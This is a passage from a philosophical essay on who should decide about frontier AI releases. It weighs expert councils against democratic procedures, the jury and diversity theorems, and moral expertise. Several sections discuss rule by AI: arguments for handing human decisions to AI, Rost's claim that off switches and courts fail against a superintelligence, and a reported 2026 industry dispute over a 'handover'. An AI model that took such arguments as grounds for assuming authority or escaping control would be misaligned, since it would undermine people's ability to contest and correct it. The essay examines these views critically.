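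On Raz's account, the same body can have authority over some people and not others. His example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be under the government's authority on drug safety. Likewise, an AI researcher who knew more than the council might have no duty to obey it, while a less expert colleague would have one.

Viehoff gives an example in which expertise creates a duty to obey. Someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't give the treatment himself tells another passenger what to do. She should follow his orders, because she has a duty to try to save the patient and obeying him is the best way to do that. But the doctor's authority depends on that duty, and he doesn't have to establish that she has it. Governments usually claim to settle what people must do after weighing everything that matters, so a government that based its authority on expertise would need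 moral expertise too.

Viehoff argues that such a government would have to meet two conditions. The first is identifiability, meaning people can tell who the expert is. Suppose a citizen would judge 60% of AI releases correctly on her own, a real expert would judge 90% correctly, and a convincing fraud 30%. If she picks the real expert only half the time, she is still right 60% of the time and gains nothing by deferring. Viehoff says she must be better at identifying the expert than at judging the original question. That is slightly too strict, since even a fraud is sometimes right, but deference does little good when people can't tell experts from frauds.

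The second condition, convergence, is that most people identify the same expert. A government has to rule a whole community, which it can't do if each citizen has a duty to obey someone different.

People can often agree on technical experts because they can check the results. Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and patients who disagree about medicine can compare doctors' success rates. But people can assess an expert's past moral decisions only by their own moral views. Ruth and Daniel agreed about the risk of a model but not about how bad a catastrophe would be, so Ruth might look at the list of approved models and think the council had judged well, while Daniel thought it had been reckless. They could agree on some general virtues, such as open-mindedness, but so many people have these virtues that they wouldn't be enough to single out twelve people.

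Viehoff doubts that citizens could obey the right experts for long without knowing why, the way children obey their parents. If citizens obeyed anyone with a seat on the council, people would compete for seats without bothering to become experts. Citizens who didn't know they were supposed to be obeying experts wouldn't notice the decline in expertise, and the council's members would have little reason to tell them.

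Viehoff's argument would work even in a society that did not value equality, since it concerns only whether obeying the expert helps people act well. It also avoids the dispute over who counts as reasonable. However, it would no longer apply if nearly everyone came to agree on values and on who judged them best. Viehoff thinks this is unlikely, and the present disagreements about AI support his view.

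### A council whose power the legislature can take back

Now suppose the legislature creates the council by law. The law forbids the release of any model that would give an untrained person more than a stated chance of making a biological weapon. The council tests models and blocks those above the limit. Its members serve fixed terms, and the legislature can change the limit, overturn a decision or abolish the council.

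A company would still have to obey, and the same twelve people might give the order. But the order would bind the company because of the law, as a public health officer's order does, so nobody would need the authority tenet to justify it.

Viehoff's theory allows for this. He imagines a democracy that has given its citizens a duty to avoid spreading disease. If following the government's chief scientist is the best way to do that, the scientist may have authority over them. He also separates the claim that people must obey experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from something other than expertise. Experts have no right to such an office, but voters and legislators can favor them when filling it. The public will benefit from a more reliable official even if most people can't tell how reliable she is.

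The legislature would still have to defend its choice of scientists. In a passage that Brennan quotes in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Estlund agrees that handing the right issues to the right experts would improve political decisions, but he adds that "The trick is knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on". Justifying the choice is easier when the law requires only test results, because the legislature has to show that the council's members can run good tests, not that they have better values than everyone else. If the law instead required the council to approve any model whose benefits outweighed its risks, the members would be deciding how much risk the public should accept, and reasonable people would again have grounds to object to them.

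Being able to replace the council also helps with unknown biases, but only if someone discovers its mistakes in time. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies. The law could require a delay between the council's approval and such a release to give the legislature time to intervene. The delay would help only if legislators had evidence from someone other than the council and the company.

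In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) asks whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. After a frightening accident, a legislature might vote to give up its power over the council for good. The law would have a democratic origin, but voters ten years later would live under a council they had not chosen and could not remove. They would have as much reason to ask "why them and not me?" as if the scientists had appointed themselves.

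## Political equality and the test case of rule by AI

Estlund's reply to epistocracy still depends partly on results, since he wants a political procedure to do better than chance. Other philosophers defend equal political power on grounds that would hold even if an unequal system made better decisions.

A hard case for them is an elected legislature that is about to allow the release of a model with a 2% chance of killing everyone on Earth, while the council of twelve AI scientists would allow only a safer version with a 0.1% chance. With 8 billion people alive, the difference is about 150 million expected deaths. An instrumentalist, who judges political systems only by their results, will ask whether anyone would keep the equal procedure in that case.

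### Equality that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what serves those interests, and each tends to judge from the standpoint of their own life. Christiano concludes that a government must treat people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. Equal voting meets this requirement because anyone can check that the votes are equal.

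Suppose the council approves a model that will put most translators out of work. The scientists may have given translators' interests the same weight as their own. But a translator who disagrees can't tell whether they did, and she knows that no translator sits on the council. If the decision had gone to a vote and she had lost, she could at least see that her vote counted as much as any scientist's.

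Christiano accepts that democratic authority has limits. He thinks that if a majority passed a law taking the vote away from a minority, the law would have no authority, because it would publicly treat the minority as inferiors. The 2% gamble doesn't obviously cross that limit, because it endangers everyone alike.

The philosopher Richard Arneson, an instrumentalist, replies that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless the arrangement produces the best results. His argument is hard to reject in the disaster case. Seeing that one's vote counted equally has some value, but few people would accept an extra 1.9% chance of everyone's death for it.

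The legislature's procedure is also less equal than it looks. If the legislature is the US Congress, about 96% of the people it puts at risk have no vote in American elections. A Brazilian who might die in the catastrophe can see that she had no say in the decision.

### A fair way to settle disagreements

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people need common policies even though they disagree in good faith about what those should be. They can't pick a decision-maker by asking who gets the right answers, because they disagree about which answers are right. Majority voting respects each person by giving her view as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's.

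Waldron has used this argument mainly against letting judges strike down laws, and he points out that judges also take a vote when they disagree. The twelve scientists would have to do the same, and might approve a model by seven votes to five. Their defenders would then have to explain why only twelve votes count. The scientists' greater knowledge is a good answer only if the dispute is about a test result.

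Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make a related argument about the values that developers build into AI models. If someone could prove which values were correct, that would justify imposing them. Nobody can, and reasonable people disagree, so advocates of democratic alignment hope to justify the choice of values by giving everyone affected a say.

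Steingrüber and Baum think the democrats' most promising complaint is that experts would be coercing people through the models. But democrats would have to show that a model's values can coerce its users, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix it and that an expert one couldn't. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards combining the two processes. For example, the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any it missed.

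Waldron's argument does little to rule out the 2% gamble, since it gives equal weight to people who would take the risk and people who wouldn't. It also works best for decisions that the losing side can later campaign to reverse.

One remedy is to require a two-thirds majority for any irreversible step. With 100 voters, 34 could then block 66, so an opponent's vote would count for more than a supporter's. That seems to violate Waldron's principle, although an ordinary majority could adopt the requirement and later repeal it. Voters who want to keep their equal power have a reason to adopt the requirement, because a majority that delays a release can change its mind next year. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if patients die before a model finds a cure, but the survivors can still decide again.

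### Having nobody above you

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim not to be anyone else's inferior. A servant has this claim even if her master is kind. Everybody has to obey the state, but if all citizens have the same opportunity to influence its decisions, no citizen stands above another. Under the council, twelve people would stand above everyone else.

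Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, has a similar ideal. He thinks people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) compares this ideal with Kolodny's ideal of "having no other individual as master", which Kolodny thinks republicans should adopt instead. Citizens could object to the council on both grounds, but the two ideals lead to different conclusions when the ruler is a machine.

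An instrumentalist can reply that people sometimes accept orders from a superior for good reason. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain without becoming his inferiors for life. Kolodny's complaint is therefore much weaker against a brief power to stop one release than against permanent rule by the council. The complaint is also hard to weigh against 150 million expected deaths. In a review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) observes that philosophers still struggle to specify what meaningful social equality is.

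### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws as their own. They defer blindly when they have to obey decisions they have no control over. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can get a second opinion or change doctors, but a citizen under the council can do neither. Lafont has the same worry about letting randomly chosen citizens decide for everyone else. She also doubts that such shortcuts produce better results, because a good policy may fail if the people who have to live by it still think it is wrong.

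The obvious reply is that people defer to bridge engineers nearly all the time and are better off for it. But elected governments regulate bridges, and when one collapses, everybody learns that something went wrong. A catastrophic AI model might give no such warning.

Irreversible mistakes therefore strengthen both sides of the argument. They make it more important that the best judge decides, and more dangerous to defer to someone who only seems to be the best judge. In the disaster case, the council's 0.1% figure is true by stipulation, but real citizens would have to take the council's word for it unless someone outside the council could check.

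### A ruler without human failings

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) tests these theories on an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI.

Some objections to epistocracy might fail against rule by AI. An AI needn't own shares or want a job at the company it regulates. Nobody has to claim that graduates are wiser than other citizens, so Estlund's question "why them and not me?" loses much of its force. But his qualified acceptability requirement might still exclude an AI whose wisdom reasonable people doubted. Kolodny's complaint seems to disappear too, because if a machine decides everything and nobody can influence it more than anyone else, people are equally powerless and none has another person as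 master.

A real AI would have a developer who chose its training data and could retrain it. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) warns that training gives a model its own biases about what to notice, and that AI government would concentrate the ability to correct mistakes among developers and operators. Those people would have a higher standing than everyone else, so Kolodny's complaint would apply to them.

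Pettit's complaint holds even if no human controls the machine. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would still dominate citizens who couldn't effectively contest its decisions. But Luck (2025) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad".

Rost thinks theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements, such as accountability and the possibility of shutting it down, and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the AI's powers and keeping the arrangement from breaking down under stress. The other two failures are that citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons and that it would dominate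 them. Rost thinks these need new political theory. Christiano's test has the same problem, because citizens might be unable to tell whether the AI was treating them as equals, even if it was.

Rost also argues that safeguards that work independently against human officials would tend to fail together against a superintelligence. For example, neither a court nor an off switch helps much if nobody can tell when the AI has gone wrong.

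If a people has no collective will independent of the procedures for expressing it, as Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, then an AI could not avoid these problems by working out what the people want and doing it. They discuss Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who should run the country. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help citizens understand one another, but not to make binding decisions. They see deferring to a superintelligence as a form of what Lafont calls blind deference.

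### The case for handing over

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. He thinks AIs could become more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster. He says the handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, and until they have a good record on lower-stakes work such as running a company.

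Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that people would lose their say by arguing that taking away one person's vote would have been worth it if doing so had prevented a war that wiped out a continent. The future may contain vastly more digital minds than humans, so wise AI rule could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost power. But this calculation assumes that digital minds can be conscious and that the ruling AIs would treat them better than people would. Anyone who doubts either assumption will estimate a much smaller benefit.

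The essay also compares the handover to electing representatives. Voters can dismiss their representatives, so the comparison works only if people can take power back from the AIs. Adelstein discussed whether people could do so on a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, where the alternative was for humanity to "tie ourselves to the mast".

The essay also suggests giving digital minds political rights, after which they might outvote humans. The AIs would then rule as a majority of equal voters, not because they knew more, so this wouldn't be epistocracy. It would raise a different problem of equality, because a developer who could make a million copies of a friendly AI could win an election with them.

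Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* has a narrower aim. People would defer to AIs on how to deal with the risks of powerful AI, but would keep their options open and stay in control of longer-run decisions that depend on values.

### What a people achieves for itself

Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. This objection applies even to rule by an AI that is always right. The loss falls on the people as a group, as distinct from its individual members.

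Imagine one country that abolishes slavery after decades of argument and campaigning, and another where a wise machine orders abolition. Both get the same good law and have kind and brave individuals, but only the first country's people have accomplished something together.

This is a real loss, but the enslaved people would have good reason to prefer the machine if it acted decades sooner. The objection is even weaker in the disaster case, because a people must survive to achieve anything. An AI that only prevented catastrophes would also leave plenty for people to achieve. Donahue's argument is strongest against an AI that takes over all of politics.

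### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people who knew about internal discussions. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

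Executives at rival companies objected to the general idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that people in AI safety circles very commonly expect a handover, though only some of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished governing, which he doesn't want AI to do, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save many lives. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

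Amodei called governance by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had used the same words about a gradual handover earlier that month. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

Amodei's denial leaves open what his employees think. But Mills had also written that Amodei himself, among others, thinks it becomes irrational to refuse AI control once AI can prevent disasters better than any person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction between governing and doing tasks. But in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems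 hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, which is harder to place because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

In the same post, as Castro reported, Amodei ruled out giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Taken literally, this is stricter than any position consistent with the disaster case, because it would keep the legislature in charge even at a 2% risk of extinction.

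Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, doubts that the company lives up to the principle. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody has voted on that. Amodei said in September that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, but that it would take years to set up. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. The criticism is fair, though it applies equally to the rivals who spoke up for human control.

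### Which objections survive

If people knew for certain that the legislature would take the 2% gamble and the council wouldn't, no objection from equality would be strong enough to protect the legislature's power over that release. But this would justify only letting the council stop the release. It wouldn't justify letting the scientists run everything else or keep that power permanently.

Making the ruler wiser wouldn't meet the objections of Christiano, Pettit or Lafont, because wisdom doesn't help people see how the ruler treats them or contest its decisions. Waldron's argument also holds as long as people disagree with the AI about values. Kolodny's objection applies fully to a company that governs through its model. It would fail against a machine that nobody controls, but no such machine exists.

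Christiano's demand for visible equality and Lafont's demand for control hold up best in both cases, as conditions on any power to prevent disaster. Citizens don't have the certainty that the disaster case assumes. They can't tell whether a council or an AI deserves their trust unless they can check its work, and they need to be able to take the power back to correct a mistake.

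## Whether many ordinary people can judge better than a few experts

The objections from consent and equality apply even if the council of scientists would make better decisions than the public. Epistemic democrats doubt that it would. They defend democracy at least partly because it tends to reach good decisions, and the boldest think a large, varied group of ordinary people will usually do better than a few experts. They rely heavily on two mathematical results, one about voting and one about solving problems together.

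### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, only one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether another has made one. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

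Suppose three voters are each right 55% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. Together they give the majority a 57.5% chance of being right. For any odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance is the sum of

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every number of correct votes k that makes a majority.

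| Voters | Accuracy of each | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 57.5% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 11 experts | 70% | 92% |
| 101 experts | 70% | over 99.99% |
| 1,001 | 45% | under 0.1% |

If 101 voters each have an independent 55% chance of being right, about 56 will be right on average, but chance often shifts that number by five or more, which can leave the correct voters in the minority. With 1,001 such voters, about 551 will be right on average, and chance typically shifts that number by only 16 or so, which is rarely enough to change the outcome. By the same arithmetic, if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong, and one voter picked at random is more likely to be right.

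Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote of about 200 people who are each right 55% of the time is as reliable as one of eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time. But an epistocrat can also use the theorem to argue for a larger panel of 101 experts, because it implies that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones whose members are equally accurate.

Adding people can also make a group's judgment less accurate. If three experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but adding two voters who are each right 55% of the time lowers that figure to 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups judge better. If voters are independent, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the voter's probability of being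 right. This gives a 70% expert about 4.2 times the weight of a 55% voter.

That looks like a formula for Mill's plural voting, but it requires knowing how accurate each person is. If the system's designers can't tell, they may exclude a good judge.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Two people who read the same misleading report may make the same mistake even if they never meet.

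In a hypothetical public vote on whether a model is dangerous, everyone relies on the same published tests. There is an 80% chance that the tests are sound, in which case each voter is right 60% of the time, and a 20% chance that they are misleading, in which case each voter is right 40% of the time. A majority of 1,001 voters is right about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always right when the tests are sound and nearly always wrong when they are misleading. A majority of 100 million is also right about 80% of the time. Each voter is right 56% of the time on average, so if their errors were independent, by Condorcet's theorem a majority of 1,001 would almost always be right.

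Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that large groups, though still fallible, can judge better than small ones even when voters do worse than a coin toss on some questions. This holds as long as voters' accuracy is above 50% by any given amount at least as often as it is below 50% by that amount.

The same limit applies to experts who share evidence. Once a group has a few hundred members, better evidence helps much more than extra voters. Cutting the chance of misleading tests from 20% to 10% would raise the limit to 90%, while adding another million voters would do almost nothing.

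A persuasive leader can do even more damage. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, studies a model in which some voters follow an opinion leader instead of their own judgment. If the leader is wrong, and voters who judge for themselves are right 55% of the time, the group can expect to lose its correct majority once more than one in eleven voters follows the leader. If independent voters are right 70% of the time, the group can withstand more than a quarter of its voters following. Making voters more independent can help as much as making them more accurate. In the 70% case, if 20% of voters follow a mistaken leader, reducing that share to 14% helps the majority about as much as raising independent voters' accuracy to 75%.

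Discussion before a vote leads people to rely on more of the same sources, but it also shows each of them evidence they had missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it should improve judgment in most cases, though it can also spread an error through the whole group.

### Estlund's doubts about voters

Estlund's own theory requires democracy to do better than chance, but he thinks the jury theorem provides "too shaky a basis", mainly because he doubts its assumption that voters are right more than half the time. A widespread prejudice could easily push them below that.

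A voter can also do better than chance and still be wrong more than half the time. Suppose there are ten possible policies for a new model and one of them is best. A random choice would be right 10% of the time, so a voter who picks the best policy 20% of the time does twice as well as chance. But if the ballot asks only whether to adopt that policy, and she votes yes only if she would have picked it from the ten, she is wrong 80% of the time. Estlund calls this the disjunction problem, because "no" covers nine different alternatives.

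The political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin partly answer this by arguing that if the ballot lists all ten policies, and each voter has a 20% chance of picking the best one and about a 9% chance of picking each of the others, the best policy will almost certainly win in a large electorate. This result doesn't hold if a bad policy is more popular than the best one. A referendum on AI also might well offer only yes or no, instead of all ten policies.

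Voters' accuracy is also hard to check, because someone has to know the right answers, and where someone does, a vote adds little. Researchers could ask people to predict things that can be checked later, such as how many jobs an industry will lose within two years, but good results wouldn't show that the same people can judge the risk of extinction.

### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

The other result concerns people searching for a good solution among many. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated the search with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver was a simple program with three step sizes. A program with steps of 1, 4 and 11, for example, checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when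 none of its steps led to one. In a group, each program started where the last had stopped, until none could improve on the result.

Hong and Page compared the ten programs that did best alone with ten picked at random. In a typical run, the best ten averaged 87.1 individually and the random ten 85.6, but working together, the best ten reached 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. The best programs tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random group's advantage was smaller because the best group was more varied.

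They also proved a theorem, which a small example illustrates. Four drafts of a safety rule are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Priya can improve the 25-point draft to 50 and the 75-point draft to 100, but she can't improve the 50-point draft. Tom can improve only that one, to 75. If each starts from a random draft, Priya ends with 75 points on average and Tom with about 69. Together they always reach 100, while two copies of Priya get stuck at 50 if they start from the 25-point or 50-point draft.

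The theorem assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, nobody always finds the best one, and one person is the best individual problem-solver. It also assumes that, for any solution short of the best, somebody can improve it. Under these conditions, a large enough group picked at random from a big enough pool will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

### Thompson's criticism

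The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. She found a counterexample in which two solutions have the same value, so people can go back and forth between them without making progress. Assuming that all solutions have different values fixes this. But the theorem then amounts to little more than its premises, that a group that can always find the answer does better than one person who can't.

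The group of "the best" consists of copies of one person because the theorem allows unlimited copies of everyone. Thompson imagined drawing fifty problem-solvers at random from a set of six, with repeats allowed. The fifty will almost certainly include all six. If we instead draw 10,000 the same way and keep the best fifty, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best problem-solver. Page had applied the theorem to a company hiring 200 people from thousands of applicants, but the company can't hire copies of its best applicant. Real people also wouldn't behave like copies, since ten people painting a house would divide up the work, while ten identical programs might all paint the same wall.

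Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result, but she thought it showed the value of randomness. Groups she chose for the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random group. She also said the score could just as well be called hostility, since it only counted how often two programs disagreed.

Hong and Page had already acknowledged that their simplified version made some of the assumptions trivial, and said that in a more general version the best problem-solvers are similar but not identical. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, thinks later work, including a paper by the philosopher Daniel Singer, has answered the point about randomness. Singer suggested measuring how many different methods a group's members have between them. Hong and Page's score treated steps of 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from steps of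 9, 5 and 6, so a group could get a high score without having many different steps.

That answers one of Thompson's objections, but not her complaint about applying the theorem to people. Another problem is that success on one set of random values doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" programs were hardly experts. Duijf credits this point to two papers by largely the same group of philosophers, who found that diverse groups could still beat real experts when there were enough different methods available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reaches what seems the fairest conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but Hong and Page's models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

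### Landemore's case for including everyone

The political theorist Hélène Landemore made the best-known use of these results in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that for most political problems, good discussion followed by majority voting is likely to produce better decisions than any undemocratic procedure, including a council of experts. She reasons that nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face, so nobody can tell whose way of thinking will help. The simplest way to get the necessary variety of thinking is to include everyone.

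This is a good argument against a fixed council of twelve AI scientists. If AI caused a sudden fall in tax revenue, machine-learning experts might have no useful ideas, while an accountant might see the answer. But the argument doesn't show that everyone must take part. Vandamme notes the philosopher José Luis Martí's objection that a selected group could be more competent and just as diverse, if the people left out would add neither competence nor diversity. For instance, an epistocrat could choose engineers, economists, nurses and tax lawyers who had all passed an exam.

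In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) argues that Landemore's reasoning, once corrected, supports including everyone above some level of ability, which is a form of epistocracy. He also proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, because some members of the diverse group make solutions worse and the group can become deadlocked. He doesn't claim that this theorem describes politics. He uses it to show that small changes in the assumptions reverse the Hong-Page result.

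Romaniega also finds a contradiction. In Hong and Page's theorem everyone ends up agreeing on the answer, but Landemore accepts that real discussion rarely ends in agreement. The theorem reaches unanimity by assuming that everyone ranks solutions the same way and can recognise an improvement. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* similarly argues that Landemore relies on an "oracle assumption" and so underestimates how complex political problems are. It still defends diversity, using a model in which each extra person who thinks the same way adds less than the last, and it favours choosing people by lot over both elections and epistocracy.

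Finally, the economist John Weymark proved that the theorem can't apply to a choice between only two options. If the options are to release a model or hold it back, the theorem requires that somebody can move from the wrong one to the right one. That person would always find the right answer, but the theorem also requires that nobody always does. Diversity might help people design safeguards for a model, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to help them decide whether to release the model.

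### How well frontier AI fits the conditions

At a cattle fair in 1906, the scientist Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of an ox's weight and found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the truth. Many visitors to a cattle fair know something about cattle. Galton's visitors could also all look at the ox, and they had no reason to err in the same direction.

Questions about frontier AI are often new, so people have to compare it with older technologies, and a bad comparison can mislead nearly everyone. Both the AI experts and the generalist forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress. Adding more people with the same expectations wouldn't have corrected the error.

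Much of the evidence is also secret. The public and most outside experts rely on what the companies publish, so they tend to make the same errors, which limits how accurate a large group can be. A thousand citizens who read the public version of Anthropic's risk report would all have lacked the examples that worried METR.

Persuasion is a danger because the companies that hold the evidence also have a financial stake in how people interpret it. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, misleading one voter in eleven is enough to make the majority no more accurate than a coin toss. The same tactics might work on a panel of experts if many of them depended on the companies for jobs or research funding.

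Voters and experts both improve when they can see their mistakes. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, thousands of people find out within a year. But people would learn from a catastrophe too late, and a long period without one would be weak evidence that their judgment had been good. Voters might also become less accurate as the electorate grows, because each has less reason to study the question, whereas the jury theorem assumes that their accuracy stays the same.

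### Where more people should help

Wide participation should improve accuracy most when each new person brings new evidence. Nurses know whether an AI system saves time on their ward, and translators know what has happened to their pay. Their reports have different sources, so one person's mistake needn't affect the rest. People can also help identify what serves the majority by voting for what serves themselves, but this method ignores how much each person gains or loses. A policy that saves 60 people an hour a year and puts 40 people out of work would win by 60 votes to 40.

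A large and varied group is also well suited to finding faults in a released model, because different users try different things. Engineers can check a reported fault by reproducing it, so the group doesn't have to vote on whether it is real. Such a group is similarly suited to listing the harms that a safety rule should cover, as long as someone checks the suggestions. A few hundred people from many backgrounds might find most of the faults and harms that the whole country would, because people with similar experience tend to notice the same things.

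Most people have no evidence of their own about whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon, and publishing the evidence could be dangerous. Several teams of specialists running their own tests would be a better check than a referendum, especially if the company didn't choose all the teams. Neither theorem gives a reason to trust a majority of voters or experts on the chance of a catastrophe this century, because nobody has shown that either group's judgments are accurate or that their errors are independent.

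## Whether moral experts exist and could settle how much risk to accept

Even if the chance of catastrophe were known exactly, someone would still have to decide whether to accept it. If some people are experts on right and wrong, as others are on bridges or drugs, perhaps they should decide. This would work only if some people judge moral questions better than most, outsiders can tell who they are, and everyone else has good reason to defer to them. Each condition could hold without the next. A hermit might have excellent moral judgment that nobody knows about, and people who did know about it might still have reason to make up their own minds.

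### Whether philosophers judge better

In the mid-twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that their subject gave them any special standing on practical questions. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, so philosophers who analyse them stay neutral about how to behave. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers know nothing about right and wrong that the general public doesn't. When an editor invited him to contribute to a book focused on nuclear weapons, he declined and doubted that philosophy had anything to offer on the threat.

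Peter Singer attacked this view in "Moral Experts" (1972, reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*). He argued that to reach a sound moral conclusion, a person has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and watch for bias, such as his own desire to eat meat. Someone who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should get this right more often than someone who doesn't.

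In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), Singer gives examples of what philosophers can do. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet they don't condemn people for not giving a similar sum that would save a child in a poor country. Singer argues that these beliefs are inconsistent, but accepts that someone could make them consistent by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown.

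Finding such inconsistencies takes skill, but it doesn't settle which belief to give up. Suppose a country requires chemical plants to keep the yearly chance of a deadly accident below 1 in 10,000, but lets AI companies run a 1 in 100 chance of an equally deadly one. A philosopher might show that the two cases have no relevant difference. The country could then either tighten the rule for AI or relax the rule for chemical plants.

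Bernard Gesang's *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?* (2010) requires a moral expert's judgments to be correct with high probability, and for the right reasons. Gesang calls moral philosophers "semi-experts", which seems a fair description of people who are good at testing whether moral beliefs fit together.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several familiar reasons for doubting that philosophers are moral experts, including their disagreements. He doubts it because modern moral theories rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard* (2014) disputes this argument, which does seem too quick. All English speakers know the language's grammar, but some are much better at untangling a difficult sentence. Archard also allows that philosophers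 may have a limited expertise, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgments.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that about 88% thought philosophers were better than others at analysing moral questions. They were divided over whether philosophers also make better judgments. Philosophers have an obvious interest in the answer, so experiments are a better guide.

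### Experiments on philosophers

People with better moral judgment should at least be less swayed by irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. They designed a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), to give philosophers a better chance of avoiding this bias. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

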